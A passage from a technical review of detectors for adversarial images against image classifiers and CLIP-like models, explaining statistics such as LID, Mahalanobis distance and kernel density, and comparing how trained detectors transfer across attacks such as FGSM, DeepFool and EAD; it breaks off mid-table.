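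The choice of software also affects the result. The best implementation of EAD in AttackBench scored 70% for L1 on CIFAR-10, while the one in ART, a widely used library, scored 53.3% and failed on about 15% of images. For DeepFool under L2, the best implementation scored 40.6% and ART's scored 32.3%, again failing on about 15% of images. Two detection studies that report results for "DeepFool" or "EAD" can therefore have tested images with noticeably different amounts of distortion.

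## Detectors that measure hand-designed statistics

The hand-crafted measures in Wang and colleagues' claim are formulas that researchers chose in advance, such as the distance between an image's feature maps and those of clean training images. Each formula is based on an assumption about how adversarial images differ from clean ones. An attack can get past the detector if its images don't fit that assumption.

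Many of these measures treat the feature maps of one layer as a single list of numbers, which makes each image a point in a high-dimensional space. Researchers think clean images lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold, much as the towns along a river lie near a line on a map. An attack changes the model's label for an image but not what the image shows, so it presumably pushes the image off the manifold. The detectors differ in how they look for this.

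### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured how crowded the space around an image is. Their statistic uses the output of the last hidden layer, φ(*x*). If the classifier labels the image "dog", the detector compares it with every training image *x*ᵢ of a dog and adds up

*K*(*x*) = Σ exp(−‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*ᵢ)‖² / σ²)

A low total means that few training images of dogs lie near the image classified as a dog. The bandwidth σ determines what counts as near. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 1 adds 0.37 to the total, one at distance 2 adds 0.018, and one at distance 3 adds 0.0001. If σ is too small, even clean images seem isolated, and if it is too large, every image seems to have many neighbors. The best value varies a lot between datasets. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) chose 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 3.79 for MNIST in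 *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*.

Feinman and colleagues tracked a few MNIST digits through an attack that repeats small FGSM steps. With each step, the density for the original class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed around when the label changed. The attack therefore moves an image towards the data of the wrong class, and the detector can catch the image only if it stops well short of that data.

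Feinman and colleagues describe three places where an adversarial image might end up: far from the wrong class's data, close to that data but far from the decision boundary, or close to both. Kernel density works in the first case but may fail in the other two, so they added a second statistic, which they call Bayesian uncertainty. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's neurons. The detector runs the image through the network 50 times with different neurons switched off and measures how much the output varies. This helps with images near the boundary, where small disturbances can change the output. An image close to the wrong class's data but far from the boundary is still hard to detect with either statistic.

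### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues argued that density does not capture the dimension of the data around a point. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates this dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If data points lie evenly along a line, doubling the search radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface the number quadruples, and in *m* dimensions it grows by a factor of 2*ᵐ*.

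In practice, the detector estimates LID from the distances *r*₁ to *r*ₖ between the image and its *k* nearest neighbours, where *r*ₖ is the largest:

LID = −1 / [ (1/*k*) Σ ln(*r*ᵢ / *r*ₖ) ]

Suppose a clean image lies on a line of data points, and its five nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The logarithms of 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 and 5/5 are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51, −0.22 and 0. Their average is −0.652, so the estimated LID is 1/0.652, or 1.53. The true dimension is 1, but the estimate is rough because it uses only five neighbours.

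Now an attack moves the image 3 units away from the line, at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, each distance *r* becomes √(*r*² + 9), which gives 3.16, 3.61, 4.24, 5.00 and 5.83. The logarithms of the ratios are −0.61, −0.48, −0.32, −0.15 and 0. Their average is −0.313, so the LID rises to 3.20. It rises because all five neighbours are now at fairly similar distances from the image, as they would be in a space of higher dimension.

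| Image | Distances to five neighbours | Mean distance | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.00 | 1.53 |
| Moved 3 units off the line | 3.16, 3.61, 4.24, 5.00, 5.83 | 4.37 | 3.20 |
| Moved 0.5 units off the line | 1.12, 2.06, 3.04, 4.03, 5.02 | 3.06 | 1.60 |
| Clean, where data are half as dense | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6.00 | 1.53 |

The last row shows LID's advantage over density. A clean image in a sparse region has a larger mean distance to its neighbours than the attacked image, so a detector that thresholds the mean distance would flag the clean image instead. LID depends only on the ratios between distances, so sparseness doesn't affect it. Ma and colleagues built a similar case in which an adversarial point and a clean one had the same number of neighbours within a fixed radius, the same mean distance and the same kernel density. The adversarial point's LID was 4.36, nearly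 three times that of the clean point.

In the third row, a move of half a unit raises the LID only from 1.53 to 1.60, which is hard to distinguish from the natural differences between clean images. The method can detect a move only when that move is large compared with the distance to the nearest neighbours.

Ma and colleagues expect adversarial images to have a high LID for two reasons. First, attacks can usually alter every pixel, so they can use all the dimensions of the input space, while clean data occupy far fewer. Second, an adversarial image's neighbours probably come from more than one class, and together those classes span more dimensions than any one of them. The first reason fits FGSM better than JSMA or EAD, which leave most pixels unchanged. LID may still detect those two attacks, because a change to a few pixels can spread to many features after several layers.

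Finding neighbours among all the training images would be slow, so the detector draws 100 clean images at random and looks for the nearest 20 or 30 among them. It does this at every layer, and the CIFAR-10 network in the study had 26 layers, counting steps like pooling separately, so each image gets 26 LID values. Against a Carlini-Wagner-type optimisation attack, only the values from the fully connected layers near the end separated adversarial images from clean ones, and those from the softmax output did so best.

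### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, modelled each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points, or Gaussian distribution. From the training images they computed the average feature vector μ*c* of each class *c* and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The detector then measures how far an image lies from the nearest class centre:

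*M*(*x*) = min over *c* of (φ(*x*) − μ*c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − μ*c*)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. (Lee and colleagues negate it, so a high score means a normal image.) Unlike ordinary distance, it counts a deviation as large only if the feature rarely varies that much. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, an image that deviates by 2 on the first has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, while one that deviates by 2 on the second has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16. The ordinary distance is 2 in both cases.

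Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by showing that if every class were a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds had the same covariance, the best classifier would have exactly the form of a softmax layer. A network trained with a softmax layer might therefore produce such features, although this doesn't prove that it does. As a check, they classified test images by the nearest class centre, which was about as accurate as the network's own output.

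The Mahalanobis detector's model fails if the features of a class don't form a single cloud. Suppose that on some feature half of all trucks score −2 and the other half +2. The class centre is 0, where there are no trucks, yet an adversarial image that scores 0 gets a distance of zero. A kernel density estimate would be close to zero there. The Mahalanobis detector also misses any image that an attack has moved close to the centre of the wrong class.

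*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that all classes share one covariance matrix because individual classes usually have too few examples for a reliable matrix of their own. The last hidden layer of Lee and colleagues' network produces 512 numbers per image, so a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. A matrix estimated from fewer images than features can't be inverted, and the formula requires its inverse. With a shared matrix, however, clean images from an unusually varied class get distances that are too large, and adversarial images near an unusually uniform class get distances that are too small.

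Two additions improve the detector. Before measuring the distance, the detector nudges the image with a small FGSM-like step in the direction that makes it look more normal, which Lee and colleagues found widens the difference between normal and abnormal images. The detector also measures the distance at several layers and combines the results. Lee and colleagues tested both additions on the related task of recognising that SVHN house numbers don't belong among CIFAR-10 photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the photographs, the basic version rejected 54.5% of the house numbers. The nudge alone raised this to 92.3%, the extra layers alone to 91.5%, and both together to 96.4%.

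Lee and colleagues often got a clearer signal for DeepFool images from early layers than from the last one, whereas Ma and colleagues found that LID worked best on late layers. The two groups tested different attacks and networks, so their results don't conflict, but they suggest that no single layer is the right one to measure.

### Labels and influence of the neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel introduced deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) to judge how well the training data support a prediction. At each layer, the method finds the *k* training images nearest to the input. It then counts, over all layers, how many of them have a label other than the predicted one, and checks whether this count is unusually high compared with the counts for a calibration set of clean images that the network didn't train on. According to *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest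 Neighbors* (2019), the resulting score, called credibility, is meant to expose adversarial examples.

Suppose DkNN checks ten neighbours at each of four layers, and the classifier answers "dog". If 25 of the 40 neighbours aren't dogs, and only 3 of 100 calibration images had 25 or more mismatched neighbours, the credibility of "dog" is 3%. The assumption is that an attack changes the final answer while many of the image's neighbours still have the original label. DkNN fails if the attack moves the image close to training images of the wrong class, because those neighbours then match the wrong answer. Papernot and McDaniel found that credibility also varies among ordinary test images, so low credibility doesn't prove an attack.

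In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) turned DkNN into a detector by training a small classifier on its calibrated scores. They used only the last hidden layer, because DkNN detected adversarial images very poorly when they included all layers. Their version therefore can't detect inconsistencies between early and late layers, an ability that was part of the original method's appeal. Results for "DkNN" in detection studies may come from this last-layer version.

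Cohen and colleagues' own detector, NNIF (Nearest Neighbor Influence Functions), compares two lists of training images. One contains the image's nearest neighbours in feature space. The other contains the training images that did most to produce the network's prediction, which NNIF finds with an influence function:

*I*(*z*, *x*) = −∇*L*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training image, *x* is the image under test, *L* is the network's loss, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The gradients describe how the loss changes with the network's weights, not with the pixels. The result estimates how the loss on *x* would change if *z* had counted for slightly more in training. For example, if a network has a single weight, *H* is 2, and the gradients for *x* and *z* are 0.4 and 0.6, the influence is −0.4 × 0.6 / 2 = −0.12. Because the influence is negative, counting *z* more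 would lower the loss on *x*, so *z* is a "helpful" training image. If the gradient for *z* were −0.6, the influence would be +0.12 and *z* would be "harmful".

For each of the *M* most helpful and *M* most harmful training images, NNIF records its distance from *x* in feature space and its rank among the neighbours of *x*. The most helpful training images tend to be among the nearest neighbours of a clean image, but much further away from an adversarial one. NNIF relies on this difference, so it would fail against an attack that brought the image close to the training images that support the wrong label.

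To find out which numbers matter, Cohen and colleagues tested each kind separately on DeepFool images from CIFAR-10, using the last hidden layer.

| Numbers given to the detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Distances to helpful images | 99.79% |
| Ranks of helpful images | 98.27% |
| Distances to harmful images | 82.11% |
| Ranks of harmful images | 66.14% |
| All four | 99.82% |

The distances to helpful images provide almost all of the detector's ability to recognize attacks. Ranks of harmful images add little because those images usually belong to other classes and are far away whether or not the input is adversarial. The measurements for helpful images detect DeepFool better than Carlini-Wagner, while the distances to harmful images detect Carlini-Wagner better.

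NNIF is slow because it must compute the influence of every training image on each new input. Cohen and colleagues used all 49,000 training images when training the detector, but searched only 10,000 of them when evaluating test images.

### Where learning comes in

A formula that produces 26 numbers per image still needs a rule for turning them into a decision. Ma, Lee, Feinman, Cohen and their colleagues all use logistic regression. It multiplies each statistic *s*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the image is adversarial:

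*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …)))

The weights are fitted to labelled examples. For LID, Ma and colleagues took batches of clean images, attacked a copy of each, and made a second copy with random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation. They labelled the attacked copies adversarial and the clean and noisy ones normal. They included the noisy copies so that the detector would not treat every noisy photograph as an attack. They also chose the number of neighbours, and the bandwidth for kernel density, by checking which values detected adversarial images best.

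The categories "hand-crafted" and "learned" therefore overlap. A researcher designs the statistic, but adversarial examples determine how much each layer counts and in which direction. The review by Aldahdooh and colleagues describes a more useful division between supervised detectors, whose training includes adversarial examples, and unsupervised ones, which use only clean data. LID, NNIF and the usual form of the Mahalanobis detector are all supervised. So is the full detector of Feinman and colleagues, although a kernel density score with a threshold chosen on clean images would be unsupervised.

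The number of weights to fit varies between detectors. The LID detector for CIFAR-10 has 26 weights and a constant. NNIF records 4*M* numbers per layer, and Cohen and colleagues considered values of *M* up to 500, which would give 2,000 numbers per layer. They had about 1,000 clean images and their attacked copies to fit the weights.

Fitting the weights to one attack can even give a statistic's weight the wrong sign for another. Ma and colleagues trained a detector on the Bayesian uncertainty of FGSM images, which tends to be higher than that of clean images. Against an attack that repeats FGSM-like steps 50 times without stopping when the label changes, its AUC was 2.65%, so far below chance that a detector with the opposite sign would have caught nearly all the adversarial images. The attack had probably pushed the images so far past the decision boundary that switching off neurons no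 longer changed the network's answer, and their uncertainty fell below that of clean images.

### Pixel statistics from steganalysis

Steganography hides a message in an image by making tiny changes to its pixels, and steganalysis is the search for such messages. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies steganalysis to adversarial images. The detector's statistics are computed from the pixels, so they don't depend on the image's position in the classifier's feature space. The assumption is that neighbouring pixels in a natural photograph follow regular patterns and that an attack disturbs them.

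The simpler of the two sets of statistics, SPAM, is based on differences between adjacent pixels. In a smooth patch of sky, a row of pixels might be 100, 101, 102, 103. Subtracting each pixel from the one to its left gives −1, −1, −1. If FGSM with an ε of 2 raises the first and third pixels and lowers the others, the row becomes 102, 99, 104, 101, and the differences become 3, −5, 3. SPAM records how likely each difference is, given the two before it. It considers the seven differences from −3 to 3, so there are 7³ = 343 combinations of three consecutive differences. One set of 343 numbers covers horizontal and vertical neighbours and another covers diagonal ones, giving 686 numbers per image.

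The second set, the Spatial Rich Model (SRM), uses 45 formulas to predict each pixel from its neighbours, then counts patterns in the prediction errors to produce 34,671 numbers. Liu and colleagues also built enhanced versions of both sets that give more weight to the pixels an attack would probably change. To estimate which pixels those are for DeepFool, the enhanced detector runs DeepFool on the incoming image and records which pixels change. The result is much the same whether or not the image is already adversarial.

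Liu and colleagues chose 40,000 ImageNet images at random and attacked each one, using the network VGG-16 as the classifier. They used 25,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Their detector is an ensemble of simple linear classifiers, each of which uses a random part of the statistics. They compared it with an earlier detector by Lu and colleagues, which is based on the pattern of active neurons in the late layers of the attacked network. The table gives the share of adversarial images each detector caught, with the false positive rate in brackets. FGSM's ε is on the 0–255 scale, and the Carlini-Wagner attack used κ = 0.

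| Detector | FGSM, ε = 2 | FGSM, ε = 8 | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 94.3% (5.1%) | 97.1% (2.9%) | 84.8% (14.5%) | 67.8% (30.4%) |
| SRM | 97.9% (2.4%) | 99.0% (1.1%) | 94.9% (5.6%) | 90.9% (11.9%) |
| Enhanced SRM | 98.1% (1.9%) | 99.4% (0.7%) | 95.3% (5.0%) | 93.4% (7.7%) |
| Late-layer activity | 82.6% (16.6%) | 95.4% (5.1%) | 60.1% (41.6%) | 51.9% (46.7%) |

How hard DeepFool is to detect depends on the detector. The enhanced SRM detector caught 95.3% of DeepFool images. The detector that relies on the network's late layers did only a little better than guessing on the same images, although it had caught 95.4% of FGSM images at ε = 8. For every detector, though, FGSM is the easiest attack to catch, even at ε = 2, followed by DeepFool and then Carlini-Wagner. Enhanced SRM's false positive rate is about seven times as high for DeepFool as for FGSM at ε = 8.

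These figures also apply only if the defender knows which attack to expect, because Liu and colleagues trained and tested a separate detector for each attack. They suggest running several detectors side by side, which would produce more false positives. Their four enhanced SRM detectors, for FGSM at ε = 8, a repeated version of FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, have false positive rates of 0.7%, 1.2%, 5.0% and 7.7%. If an image is treated as adversarial when any of the four flags it, the combined rate is between 7.7% and 14.6%, depending on how often they flag the same clean images.

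Pixel statistics need large images. Liu and colleagues report that their method does not work very well on MNIST or CIFAR-10 because the images are too small. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels per colour channel from which to estimate SPAM's 343 combinations, while VGG-16's input has about 50,000. Most comparisons of detectors use small images, so they don't test this method on the large images that suit it best.

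### Feature attribution

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) built a detector on one of the simplest, leave-one-out, which sets one pixel value to zero and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Repeating this for every value takes 3,072 runs of the classifier for a CIFAR-10 image. The detector then computes the interquartile range of the results, which is the width of their middle half. This range tends to be larger for adversarial images than for clean ones.

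Yang and colleagues suggest that attacks move images to an unstable part of the classifier's decision surface. A calculation with two classes shows how this could happen. If one class leads by 4 logits and blanking a pixel cuts the lead to 3.8, its probability falls from 98.2% to 97.8%. If it leads by only 0.1 and blanking the same pixel puts it 0.1 behind, its probability falls from 52.5% to 47.5%, a drop about 13 times as large. An image that has barely crossed the decision boundary is thus easier to detect with this statistic than one far beyond it, so DeepFool's small steps don't necessarily help it evade detection.

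The statistic works poorly on adversarial images that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. Yang and colleagues therefore extended it to neurons in the middle layers, where they expected some uncertainty to remain, and combined the results with logistic regression. They call this version ML-LOO.

How well ML-LOO detects DeepFool images depends on the network. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, its AUC was 99.4% for DeepFool and 99.7% for FGSM, and at a 1% false positive rate it caught 89% of DeepFool images and 82% of FGSM images. With a DenseNet, its AUC was 97.6% for DeepFool and 100% for FGSM, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 24% of DeepFool images, compared with 99% of FGSM images.

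### Vision transformers and image-text models

Researchers designed most of these statistics for convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small filters. Many current systems use vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and pass information between them through a mechanism called attention. *Protego* (2025) describes a detector for three such models. It uses the token from which the transformer makes its prediction, which is a list of numbers that gathers information from the whole image. It also relies on the observation that the model attends to different regions in adversarial images. A trained classifier separates adversarial images from normal ones, with an AUC above 95% for each of six attacks.

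*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied older statistics to CLIP and two similar models that link images with text. CLIP, the best known model of this kind, turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings and classifies a picture by finding the closest caption, such as "a photo of a cat". The statistics were LID, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density and the mean distance to the nearest neighbours. The paper found that these models' embeddings vary mostly along a few directions, more so than the features of an ordinary classifier, which leaves many directions along which clean images hardly vary.

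They also proved a condition under which distance should work. If clean embeddings lie within a distance α of the manifold and adversarial ones lie more than 3α away, an adversarial embedding is, on average, further from a random clean embedding than its clean original is. The proof doesn't cover attacks that stop closer to the manifold, as minimum-norm attacks might. The main experiments use ten-step attacks that try to move the embedding within a perturbation limit of 8/255, rather than attacks like DeepFool or EAD that minimise the perturbation.

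Against such attacks on a version of CLIP, all four statistics reached an AUC of 100% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at least 96% on ImageNet. The results varied more for ALBEF, which has an extra encoder that fuses the image and text embeddings. The table shows AUCs for ALBEF on ImageNet.

| Statistic | Attack on the image embedding | Attack on the fused embedding |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 91.9% | 78.8% |
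| Mean neighbour distance | 98.6% | 51.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.9% | 81.4% |
| Kernel density | 96.8% | 66.8% |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues computed only LID from the fused embedding. They computed the other three from the image encoder's output, which an attack on a later stage may barely change. A statistic can therefore fail because the detector measures it in the wrong part of the network. But LID also lost 13 points, so measuring in the right part isn't enough by itself.

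*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each image with a fixed set of general text prompts in seven categories and summarises the similarities in 43 statistics. Some measure how strongly the image matches each category. Others measure whether related prompts get similar scores, how far the scores are from those of clean images (again a Mahalanobis distance), and how much the scores change when the detector slightly shifts or blurs the image.

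A small neural network with about 52,000 weights turns the 43 numbers into a decision, so this detector relies far more on learning than the LID detector, which has 26 weights. Trained only on PGD images, it had an AUC of 90.4% to 98.7% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, depending on the dataset and model. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran that attack at a high confidence setting (κ = 10) and did not test DeepFool or EAD.

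## Detectors trained on adversarial examples

A researcher can build a detector by attacking a large set of images and training a neural network to tell the altered copies from the originals. The network learns its own features, so the researcher does not have to design a formula by hand. Those features depend on the attack used to produce the training images, and a real attacker may use a different one.

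### Four designs

The simplest design is a second image classifier with two classes, clean and adversarial. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained an ordinary classifier, attacked its training images, and trained a separate detector on the pixels of both the clean and attacked images. The detector shares no layers with the classifier, so it has to find traces of the attack in the image itself.

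Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small network to a hidden layer of the classifier. They trained the classifier as usual and froze its weights. The added network takes that layer's feature maps as input and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. For CIFAR-10, they trained it on 45,000 images and an attacked copy of each. Attaching it to a middle layer worked best for FGSM, while a later layer worked best for DeepFool.

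In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) started with a statistical test that compares a batch of inputs with the training data. On MNIST, the test needed about 50 FGSM images or 100 JSMA images to detect an attack reliably, and it could not identify which inputs in a mixed batch were adversarial. To flag single images, they added a class for adversarial inputs to the classifier, so a ten-digit network has eleven classes. They made adversarial examples from a first network's training images, then trained a new network on batches that were two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial.

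Unlike the other designs, this one changes the classifier itself by adding a class. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the new network classified about 0.5% of clean digits as adversarial. On DREBIN, a dataset of Android apps that includes malware, the method failed against FGSM, which fooled the network about 92% of the time both before and after retraining. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review, notes that the networks in these experiments were small and had few classes, so it is unclear whether the method works for larger networks with more classes.

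Wang and colleagues' detector takes feature maps from five layers and treats them as a sentence of five words. The idea is that a perturbation is barely noticeable in the first layers and has a growing effect in later ones, much as the mood of a sentence can become clear only as it goes on. In a ResNet-34 classifier, the five maps have different sizes, so the detector uses four small modules, each with a convolution and a pooling step, to bring them to a common size. Each module converts a map to the size of the next one in the sequence, so the first map passes through all four, the second through three, and the last through none. The detector then averages each channel, which leaves 512 numbers per map.

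These five lists of numbers go into TextCNN, an existing small network for classifying sentences. It has 400 filters, 100 each for spans of one, two, three and four words. In ordinary text, a two-word filter can respond to "not good", whose meaning neither word reveals alone. Here the lists take the place of words, so the same filter can respond to a change between one layer and the next. Each filter slides along the sequence of lists and keeps only its largest response, and a final layer turns the 400 responses into probabilities for "clean" and "adversarial". The whole detector has about two million weights.

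### Training on large perturbations and testing on small ones

All four designs do well in most tests on images made by the training attack with the same settings. Changing only the size of the perturbation can defeat them. Gong and colleagues trained a detector on CIFAR-10 images altered by FGSM with ε = 0.03, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps, and tested it at other values of ε.

| FGSM's ε in the test | Share of adversarial images caught |
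|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.03 (as in training) | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% |

The detector flagged only 0.04% of clean images. Metzen and colleagues found the same asymmetry for several attacks. Detectors trained on a small ε worked reasonably well on a larger one, but not vice versa.

The position of the learned threshold can explain this. Suppose a detector computes one number per image, which averages 1 for clean images, 3 for small perturbations and 9 for large ones. A detector trained on large perturbations learns a threshold of about 5, halfway between 1 and 9, so it misses the small ones. A detector trained on small perturbations learns a threshold of about 2 and catches both.

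The lower threshold also flags more of the unusual clean images. Grosse and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared training attacks. After training on JSMA images, their network assigned many of the clean digits it misclassified to the adversarial class, which it did not do after training on FGSM images. They suggest that JSMA images lie between the clean classes, while FGSM images lie off to one side.

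Perturbations can also be too small for a detector to learn from. In a test on ImageNet photographs, Metzen and colleagues made adversarial images by repeating small gradient steps up to an L2 limit of 400, which allows an average change of about one brightness step per color value. A detector trained on these images did no better than guessing. A detector trained on perturbations three times as large identified the small ones with 78% accuracy, so they were detectable even though training on them had failed.

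Missing a small perturbation is not always harmful, since the classifier may still label the image correctly. Grosse and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images with ε = 0.275, then attacked it with weaker FGSM images (ε = 0.1) made for a different network. The first network flagged 55.7% of these images and labelled another 42.7% correctly, so only 1.6% of the attacks succeeded.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

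Detectors differ in how well training on FGSM or JSMA transfers to the other attack. Grosse and colleagues' network, trained on JSMA, flagged 77% of FGSM images at ε = 0.1 and 99.6% at ε = 0.6. When trained on FGSM, it flagged only 9.6% of JSMA images and mislabelled the rest. In Gong and colleagues' tests, training on either attack did not protect against the other. Wang and colleagues' detector transferred well in both directions on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 94.4% when trained on FGSM and tested on JSMA, and 100% when trained on JSMA and tested on FGSM (both with FGSM at ε = 0.1).

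Differences in the detectors' inputs may explain some of this. At the pixel level, FGSM makes a uniform shift while JSMA scatters extreme values, and Gong and colleagues compare the difference to that between two unrelated datasets. Several layers into the classifier, both attacks have pushed the features towards a wrong class, so they look more alike to a detector that uses feature maps. The studies also measured detection differently. One used AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, whereas the other two counted images at a fixed threshold.

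Grosse and colleagues' 9.6% probably overstates the difficulty, because they computed their attacks on the network with the extra class. JSMA changes pixels to raise the target class's score and lower the combined score of all other classes, which here include the adversarial class. JSMA therefore also worked against the detector, although nobody had designed it to.

Metzen and colleagues included DeepFool in their comparison and concluded that a detector trained on a stronger attack generally also detects weaker ones. They call an attack stronger if it fools the classifier on most images and is hard to detect even for a detector trained on it. FGSM was the weakest by this standard and DeepFool among the strongest. The table gives results for ten ImageNet classes. Half the test images were adversarial, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

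| Training attack | FGSM | Repeated steps, L-infinity | Repeated steps, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| Repeated steps, L-infinity | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| Repeated steps, L2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool, L2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

The detector trained on FGSM was right 61% of the time on the L2 version of DeepFool, while the detector trained on that version was right 84% of the time on FGSM. But strength isn't the only thing that matters. Training on repeated L2 steps gave only 63% on FGSM, the weakest attack, possibly because FGSM limits the largest change to any pixel value and the L2 attack does not. (The test set had only 500 clean images, so differences of two or three points may be chance.)

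On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool did not transfer well to the other attacks, while those trained on repeated FGSM-like steps transferred fairly well to DeepFool. Metzen and colleagues had attached the DeepFool detectors to a later layer than the others, where they may have missed traces that FGSM leaves earlier in the network. On ImageNet, all the detectors used the same layer.

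### Eleven training sets on CIFAR-100

Wang and colleagues ran the most extensive of these comparisons. They trained a detector on each of seven attacks, four of them at two settings, and tested each detector on all eleven sets of images. The table gives some of the AUCs for CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34. Numbers in brackets are ε values, and JSMA appears at the first of its two settings.

| Training attack | FGSM (0.1) | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | EAD | PGD (0.02) | AutoAttack (0.02) |
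|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (0.1) | 100% | 98.1% | 100% | 64.9% | 59.2% | 76.7% | 95.6% |
| JSMA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66.2% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 89.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 98.2% | 100% | 65.9% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepFool | 99.8% | 96.1% | 99.0% | 94.5% | 91.7% | 97.7% | 39.7% |
| EAD | 100% | 98.7% | 97.7% | 92.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 45.0% |
| PGD (8/255) | 100% | 97.3% | 100% | 71.7% | 63.8% | 94.5% | 99.8% |
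| PGD (0.02) | 99.8% | 97.8% | 99.9% | 88.4% | 84.1% | 99.5% | 100% |
| AutoAttack (0.02) | 100% | 96.4% | 100% | 72.4% | 64.2% | 95.9% | 100% |

A detector trained on FGSM is not much better than guessing against DeepFool and the Elastic-Net attack (EAD), although one trained on DeepFool catches FGSM almost perfectly. A detector trained on either DeepFool or EAD also catches the other well. One trained on the Carlini-Wagner attack does poorly against EAD, even though the two attacks differ only in EAD's L1 term.

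Perturbation size matters here too. The two PGD rows use the same attack with different perturbation limits. Lowering the limit from 8/255 (about 0.031) to 0.02 raised the AUC from 71.7% to 88.4% on DeepFool and from 63.8% to 84.1% on EAD. For AutoAttack, the same reduction added only about two points on each. Training on smaller perturbations seems to help, but it isn't enough by itself.

The drop was much smaller on CIFAR-10. The detector trained on FGSM (0.1) had an AUC of 93.7% on DeepFool and 80.8% on EAD, and the one trained on DeepFool had at least 96% on every attack, including AutoAttack. Results on SVHN were similar. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier, which labels 93.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 75.3% of clean CIFAR-100 images. Its feature maps, which are the detector's only input, are less informative for CIFAR-100.

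### Why moving the threshold would not be enough

A badly placed threshold can't explain these AUC figures. In the earlier example with averages of 1, 3 and 9, a threshold of 5 misses the small perturbations, but they still score higher than clean images, so the AUC stays high and lowering the threshold could fix the detector. An AUC of 64.9% means that the detector often scores DeepFool images below clean ones, and moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores.

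A test by Cohen and colleagues separates the two problems. They fitted the logistic regressions of four detectors based on feature statistics to FGSM images, then tested the detectors on other attacks. The table compares the CIFAR-100 results with those of detectors fitted to the test attack. All the detectors use only the last hidden layer.

| Detector | DeepFool, fitted to FGSM | DeepFool, fitted to DeepFool | EAD, fitted to FGSM | EAD, fitted to EAD |
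|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 62.4% | 76.7% | 62.7% | 78.4% |
| LID | 52.3% | 52.3% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 60.0% | 62.1% | 59.3% | 61.7% |
| NNIF | 78.8% | 84.2% | 70.5% | 72.4% |

LID has exactly the same AUC in both cases. With a single layer, the detector has only one number per image, so logistic regression can choose a threshold and a sign but can't otherwise change the order of the images. The AUC is near chance because LID fails to separate DeepFool and EAD images from clean ones at this layer, and fitting it to those attacks doesn't help.

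The Mahalanobis detector also uses one number per image here, but its scores still depend on which attack it was fitted to. This is probably because it makes a small change to each image before measuring the distance, and Cohen and colleagues tuned the size of that change for each attack. On CIFAR-10, they made it 20 times as large for FGSM as for EAD, and the detector's AUC on EAD was 68.9% when fitted to FGSM and 85.3% when fitted to EAD. DkNN's losses on CIFAR-100 may have a similar cause, since it used 490 neighbours for FGSM but only 20 for DeepFool and 10 for EAD.

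The choice of training attack matters far more when a detector has many input features. Cohen and colleagues repeated the test using all layers of the network. The table shows how detectors trained on FGSM performed on CIFAR-10, first with only the last hidden layer and then with all layers.

| Detector fitted to FGSM | FGSM | DeepFool | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
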